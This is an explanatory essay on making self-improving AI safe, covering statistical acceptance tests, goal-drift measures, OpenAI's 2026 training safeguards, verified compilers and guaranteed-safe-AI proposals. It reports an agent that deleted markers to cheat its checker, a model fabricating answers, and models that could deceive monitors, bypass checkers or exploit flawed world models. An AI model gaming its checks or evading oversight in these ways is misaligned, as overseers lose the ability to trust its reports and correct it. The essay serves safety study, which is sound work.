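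Later systems leave less of the process fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its own tools while working on a task.

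### Dividing an error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine deals with scores that rise by luck. A promising candidate has to beat the current version again on fresh data before replacing it. Repeating such a test many times would eventually let a useless change through, so Wu and colleagues fix a total error budget, δ, for the machine's whole life. This is the greatest probability they will accept of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. One way to divide it is to let the kth test spend

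αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

where αₖ is the greatest chance that this test will pass a candidate that does not help. For a total budget of 5 per cent, the sums are:

| Test | Share of the budget, αₖ | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.00833 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.00417 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.00000495 | 0.0495 |

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all but the first and last terms cancel when the shares are added. The total after K tests is δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always less than δ = 0.05. The chance of at least one mistake is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, so it stays below 5 per cent however many changes the machine tries. The tests don't have to be independent, but the machine must count the failed ones too.

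Later tests are stricter and need more data, but the amount grows slowly. If a change raises the average score by 5 percentage points, then by Wu and colleagues' formula about 9,500 comparisons are enough to give it a 90 per cent chance of passing the first test. About 20,000 are enough for the hundredth test, and about 40,000 for the millionth.

The budget limits only the risk of misjudging a new version's average score, so it is consistent with the earlier calculation that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. If a new version does something catastrophic on one input in a million, its average score hardly changes, and 40,000 comparisons have only about a 4 per cent chance of including such an input. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses.

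The method was tested on a program that learns to classify pictures. In the first round, out of 25,000 draws, the candidate was right on 3,941 pictures that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right, so the machine adopted it. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but on fresh draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the machine kept the version it had. The two tests used 0.0333 of the budget of 0.05.

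The budget was not always worthwhile. In 2,000 simulated runs that adjusted the settings of a numerical program, adopting whatever passed a quick check led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The budget prevented all such changes but used about nine times the resources. A simpler rule that allowed every test a 5 per cent risk also prevented them all, and it used fewer resources than the budget. In another simulation, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from between 3 and 4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference. It also rejected more of the useful changes, and the final scores were lower.

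The guarantee holds only if the machine cannot modify the tests or the record of the budget, and the measure of success stays the same. It does not protect against a bad measure. The agent that removed the markers did score higher, so it would pass such a test, however strict. Wu and colleagues also showed that if the strength of the evidence from each test is limited, the machine will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually, so a machine meant to improve itself a billion times would need ever stronger evidence.

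Wu and colleagues extended the approach in SEA, a 2026 system that places similar tests inside a larger agent. They have not proved that the whole agent is safe when its own changes alter the data it encounters. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, which appeared in November 2026, cites their framework.

### Measuring goal drift

A system's goals can change unnoticed while its scores improve. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such changes with a Goal Drift Index, which compares a system's output with its earlier output. The index is a weighted sum of the differences in meaning (0.38), statistical pattern (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). For example, differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, in that order, give an index of about 0.37. The process stops if the index goes above 0.44, a threshold the researchers set using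 a small number of trial tasks.

They had a small language model work on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each:

| Type of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

The model broke none of the researchers' rules in code or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of these violations were fabrications. The index missed the violations because average drift stayed well below the threshold, but separate checks on specific rules caught them.

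Sahoo and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. A more important weakness is that the index measures change in output, which is only loosely related to change in goals. It may show a large drift when a model replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and it would show none if the model's goals changed but it kept giving the expected answers.

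### When later versions differ

All these tests are of versions that already exist. Wu and colleagues point out that testing one trained model cannot establish anything certain about the training procedure that produced it. To certify the procedure, they would have to run it many times from the start and compare the results. Even then, the results would apply only to further runs of the same procedure, which a self-improving AI may replace.

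A long record of success gives only limited assurance about later versions. Even after 100 consecutive versions without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of another 100 versions without a serious failure would be only about 5 per cent. Later versions may also differ from earlier ones, since self-improvement is meant to make the system more capable.

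Zhang and colleagues did test one large change. They replaced the language model in the best agent from their SWE-bench run with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent then solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent with the same new model. The improvements therefore did not depend on the model used to find them. This is good evidence that gains in coding skill carry over to a new model, but a safeguard might not carry over so well, because a more capable model may also be better at getting round it.

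Small systems are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. A single agent that deletes its markers is enough to show that hiding a checker does not always prevent cheating, and designers of larger systems can take that into account. Experimenters could also use early versions to predict how later ones will fail, then build the later ones to test the predictions. Correct predictions across several large jumps in ability would be some reason to trust the next prediction. That reason would be weakest at the point that worried Yudkowsky most, when an AI first becomes able to deceive or resist its makers, because no earlier version could have done so.

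### What OpenAI requires before and during training

Companies training the most capable models cannot wait for this to be settled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 applied most safeguards to a model's release and required them during development only if the model reached a "Critical" level of capability.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company was also rewriting safety rules that mostly dated from 2023. According to the same article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Its rival Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. Neither company stopped developing new models.

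OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power.

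The Chinese journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) described OpenAI's procedure for approving training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that wants to train a model explains how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave well. Someone outside the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. The company also keeps tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do, so that people can investigate later. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

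Some of this resembles the automatic pause and flight recorder in *Creating Friendly AI*. The dissenting report addresses one objection to having a team check its own specification, because whoever writes the report may notice what the team overlooked. But that person, the team and the leaders with the veto all work for the same company and may share the same assumptions.

In October, after a series of incidents, OpenAI stopped giving its frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. Before its own staff use the models, and while they do, it tests the models' alignment and monitors them closely. After release,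 it also has to guard against misuse by the public.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI's training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem, which may be much longer if the model is hiding it.

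OpenAI calls this "defense in depth", and it is close to the layered security that Yudkowsky accepted only as a fallback. None of the layers involves a proof about later models. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

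## Verified successors under a fixed proof checker

Proofs about later versions already exist for compilers, whereas none of OpenAI's safeguards proves anything about later models. A compiler translates programs, usually from a language convenient for people into the machine code that a processor runs. It is itself a program, so it can translate its own next version. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, proposes compilers as a safe setting for studying self-improving AI. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve compilers, because they produce the code that runs AI models, and faster code needs fewer data centres.

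### Two generations of a compiler

A verified compiler comes with a proof that its translations are faithful. Write A(s) for the machine code that compiler A produces from a source program s. The theorem is roughly this:

For every program s and every input x, running A(s) on x gives the same output as running s on x.

Such proofs make a practical difference. *Verified CakeML compiler backend*, by Tan, Myreen and colleagues, cites a 2011 study that systematically tested many compilers and found flaws in all of them except the verified part of CompCert, a C compiler. CompCert can't compile itself because it isn't written in C. The CakeML compiler, which compiles a language of the same name, can compile itself. Its proofs are in higher-order logic (HOL), and the theorem prover HOL4 checks them.

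Two generations of such a compiler would go like this:

1. A team writes compiler A and proves in HOL that its translations are faithful.
2. The team has A translate its own source. The theorem covers every program, including A, so the resulting machine code, M₁ = A(A), behaves exactly as A does. M₁ is therefore a correct compiler.
3. Somebody writes a new version, B, which also replaces "2 × x" with "x + x" because addition is faster on their machine. They prove in HOL that B's translations are faithful too.
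4. M₁ translates B. By A's theorem, the result, M₂ = A(B), behaves exactly as B does. By B's theorem, B is correct, so M₂ is correct.

The same argument works for a third generation and, by induction, for any later one. If B replaced "x ÷ x" with 1 instead, step 3 would fail. The original program stops with an error when x is 0, but the translated one would continue, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

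Step 2 alone brings no lasting improvement, because if M₁ translates A again, it produces M₁ again. Similarly, Yampolskiy's optimising compiler soon stops improving. Chlipala therefore wants a compiler that searches many alternative programs in parallel and keeps the best. If it tries 1,000 alternatives an hour and finds a version of itself that runs 1.2 times as fast, it can try 1,200 in the next hour. Existing verified compilers do little of this searching.

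*Formal Verification*, an earlier essay by Chlipala, describes a system that does search, CryptOpt. It makes random changes to cryptographic code, such as reordering instructions, and keeps the fastest version. A verified checker then confirms that this version computes the same function as the original, so nobody has to trust the search. Chlipala suggests that a language model could propose the changes, with the same checker confirming the result.

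### What people still have to trust

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler can pass on a fault that does not appear in any source code. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker then restores the original source. Every later compiler built with the altered one inherits the alteration, although its source looks clean.

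A proof about the source alone would not prevent this. CakeML's developers avoided the problem by having the compiler compile itself inside HOL, so that the theorem covers the machine code that people run. The compiler must exist there in two forms, as a mathematical function that the prover can reason about and as a program that the compiler can read. Another tool converts one form into the other and proves that they agree. Myreen (2019) listed this conversion among the requirements in a talk on the project.

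Several links in the chain still rest on trust:

| Link | Grounds for relying on it |
|---|---|
| The formal definition of the language matches what programmers mean by it | Inspection and testing |
| The compiler preserves the behaviour of every source program | A theorem in HOL |
| The machine code implements the compiler | A theorem in HOL |
| HOL's axioms are true, and HOL4 checks proofs correctly | Long use and a small core |
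| The chip behaves like the mathematical model of it | The manufacturer's tests |

Thompson's trick could also reappear in the prover. Davis and Myreen point out that provers depend on supporting software that is often far more complex than their own critical code. The critical code may be only a few thousand lines, but the source code of the language system the prover runs on can take up 15 to 50 megabytes. Different provers can check one another's work, though in 2015 this was still difficult for large proofs.

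### One formal system for every generation

In the discussion below the compiler essay, a reader raised Thompson's trick and the Löbian obstacle. Chlipala replied with the principle that people choose one formal system at the start, including the rules for writing formulas and proofs and an algorithm for checking them. Every later program must come with a proof in that system. Under this principle, nobody ever has to invent a new formal system or prove it consistent.

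This avoids the form of the obstacle that troubled Yudkowsky in 2004, when a machine had to show that whatever its new checker accepted would be true. Here the checker stays the same, or is replaced only by one that accepts the same theorems, as Wei Dai suggested at the time. Unlike in the chain from T₃ to T₀, the system also does not weaken from one generation to the next. M₁ and M₂ both rely on proofs in HOL, and the billionth compiler could too.

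The obstacle remains for the general claim that every compiler the checker will ever accept is correct. People outside the system have to accept that claim once, when they choose the system, and the checker must still examine each new compiler.

Chlipala would also accept a proof that a suitable proof exists, which would help when the full proof is too long to write out. This requires slightly more trust. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 about consistent systems with the false axiom that they are inconsistent, and such a system would "prove" that every statement has a proof. Anyone using this shortcut must therefore trust both that the system is consistent and that its theorems about which proofs exist are true.

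As with Dai's rule, no successor can change the axioms, even to repair a false one, or install an improvement that the system cannot prove. This matters little for compilers, whose proofs rarely need unusual mathematics, but an AI doing original research might well find a reason to prefer another logic. The AI must also be unable to replace or bypass the checker. Similarly, MIRI thought in 2014 that an AI might acceptably introduce occasional errors into its own speech synthesis, but wanted strong assurance about the part that approves self-modifications.

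### What a correct compiler may still do

Even a compiler's specification can easily leave something out. Chlipala illustrates this with an email server that must show an employee all his messages but may list them in any order. Ten messages have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. A malicious server could meet this specification and still choose an order that reveals something about the boss's inbox, such as which of three million possible passwords it contains.

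A compiler has the same kind of freedom, because many different machine-code programs compute the same result. People want compilers to have this freedom because it makes improvements possible. But a compiler that serves several customers could use it to reveal one customer's confidential code to another.

Requiring a fixed order solves only part of the problem. The server might take slightly longer to answer when the boss has new mail. Or it might take the same total time but write to memory at different times, which a spy's program on the same machine could detect. The theorem about outputs holds in all these cases because it does not cover time or memory.

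Chlipala's remedy is a menu of permitted behaviours, each known to be safe. The email server, for example, could sort messages by date or by sender, but it would have to choose one rule without using anyone's secrets, then keep to it. In his words, such a system "gets to surprise us exactly once". He hopes the idea will extend to AI, and imagines a menu of plans, all respecting human rights, for future factories. A programmer can write the email server's menu in an afternoon, but someone would have to define respect for human rights precisely enough for a proof checker before writing the one for factories.

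### Guaranteed safe AI

An AI that acts in the world also needs a description of the world. A proof could show that a greenhouse controller turns the heater on whenever the thermometer reads below 3 °C. But whether the plants survive depends on the heater, the glass and the weather, which the program's code doesn't describe.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods that include such a description. A *world model* is a mathematical account of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted developers to have to provide this kind of evidence above some level of risk or capability, as builders of other safety-critical systems do.

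Suppose that in the greenhouse's world model, the inside temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the outside temperature every hour, and the heater on full power adds 2 degrees an hour. The specification is that the inside never falls below freezing. At 0 °C inside and −20 °C outside, the greenhouse loses 2 degrees in an hour and the heater replaces them. So a controller that starts above freezing can provably meet the specification for any length of time, as long as the outside temperature never drops below −20 °C.

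If a pane cracks, the temperature inside might move a quarter of the way to the outside temperature each hour. The greenhouse would settle at −2 °C on a night of only −10 °C, even with the heater on full power, and the plants would freeze. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a greenhouse with intact glass.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro applied the idea to machines that a dangerous AI might try to use. Chips would run only programs with a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines would work only when given a proof. They stressed that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. But an AI trying to mislead people could offer a true theorem about an inaccurate model, and a proof checker would accept it.

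### The critics and the replies

The main published criticism concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, because the world has no complete set of symbolic rules and people lack good enough data about it. At best, a proof would cover a rough approximation of the world for a short time. In a discussion of the argument, Omohundro answered, much as Yudkowsky and CSER had answered Rice's theorem, that people can design systems that are easy to verify. Chip makers already do this by following design rules that keep a circuit's behaviour predictable.

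That reply works well for a chip, which people design from end to end, but it is less convincing for biology. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry far beyond the current state of the art. Proving that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list would require no biology. But people would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a proof would not prevent mistakes in that decision.

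Supporters have also proposed ways to cope with a wrong model. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a monitor could compare observations with the model while the AI runs, and switch to a trustworthy backup if they disagree. People could verify plans over shorter periods, too. In the greenhouse, if it is 5 °C inside and −10 °C outside with the heater on full power, the model predicts 5.5 °C after an hour. With the cracked pane, the thermometer would read 3.25 °C, so the monitor would detect the mismatch more than three hours before the greenhouse froze. The backup would need a second heater, because a different program could do no better with the same one. This approach suits slow failures with a visible cause. It would not help if the AI could do irreversible damage in one step or deceive the monitor.

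*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a more modest case for proof. Even when code provably meets its specification, an attacker can exploit a mismatch between the specification and the world, or a side channel such as timing. The essay therefore recommends proof as one layer of defence among several, a role that depends much less on an accurate world model.

The proposal's best-known programme, run by the British government's research agency ARIA, has also loosened its aims. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA said it would consider strict bounds on risk and also estimates that become correct only in the limit, as logical induction's do, provided that these estimates incorporate adversarial training.

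Much of the work is still modelling. In a notebook for ARIA's programme, the research lab Ink & Switch develops a mathematical language for systems that mix discrete events, continuous change and chance. The examples are an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor plant. Engineers can list the parts of such systems and measure how they behave. As of late 2026, nobody has a comparable model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect.

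### The cost of proof in 2026

An early objection to verified AI was that proofs about real software take too much work. That objection is now much weaker. In the discussion of limitations, Omohundro passed on experts' expectation that AI would prove theorems at the level of someone with a PhD by 2026, and thought this would open the way to many safety applications. In December 2025, Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, reported a forecast by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Several projects in 2026 support them:

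| Project | Lines | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow checker for the language Move | 39,000 | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months (estimate) |
| Correctness proof for the CertiRocq compiler | 7,800 | About 96 hours | Several months for a similar proof |
| About 50 textbook algorithms and data structures | Over 100,000 | Weeks | No estimate |
| A small language with five compiler optimisations | About 7,400 | One weekend | No estimate |

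A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. Ilya Sergey verified Move's borrow checker with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to the organisation behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026). Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to find new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls took two days. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is the source for the textbook algorithms and the compiler proof, which was done with very little human involvement.

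*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a weekend project in which ten AI agents built a language and proved 52 theorems about it, leaving no gaps in the proofs. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote none of the code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI's ability to produce verified software seems to be catching up with its ability to produce ordinary software. The company expects automatic verification to become necessary once AI writes more code than people can review.

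When proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Somebody has to read the 52 theorems and judge whether they cover what matters. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* introduces a project in which AI agents and outside contributors build a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. One of the project's first two tasks is to define exactly what a Solidity program means. Contributors don't need to trust one another's proofs, because Lean checks them, but a mistake in that definition would affect every proof that used it. The same risk applies to work by an untrusted AI, which could propose a convenient definition as easily as a valid proof.

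These results concern the software that AI writes, not the AI itself. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a formal statement of what they should do. A verified compiler would ensure that the model runs as its code specifies, even if the model has bad goals. Chlipala considers it an open question whether such systems can meet a good definition of alignment, and suggests that people may need to design AIs that are easier to specify. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

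### The Asilomar draft

A requirement that successors stay verifiable almost became part of a widely known statement of principles. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, California. A draft principle required any AI that wrote or changed algorithms, including its own code, to preserve the "verifiable safety of the full new system". It also stated that people should do most of the design.

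The final version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), covers only AIs whose self-improvement or copying could lead to rapid growth, and requires them to be "subject to strict safety and control measures". Containment, testing or human approval could each meet this requirement, whereas the draft required grounds for believing the new system was safe. Under another principle, AI should be verifiably safe, but only "where applicable and feasible". According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), organisers revised the list after surveys and group discussions, and at least 90 per cent of participants supported each final principle.

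Steunebrink, who had tried to build a Gödel machine, disliked both versions. In his conference slides, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), he called the draft's approach "wrong and unsafe" and wrote that the new wording still missed the main problem. In his view, an AI has to understand how a chain of actions can end in a violation of ethical constraints, and it can learn this only through teaching and repeated tests. He wanted self-modifications to be small, provisional, reversible additions to the existing program. The AI would keep or drop each one based on experience, without proofs about modifications. A system called AERA already worked this way.

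Reversing a modification repairs the program but does not undo what the program did in the meantime. Steunebrink also argued that only something at least as powerful as an AI can control it, so a very powerful AI must learn to control itself before people lose the ability to switch it off. The compiler proofs are a partial counterexample, because a small checker can reject a faulty program from a far more capable author, though only for faults that people have defined.
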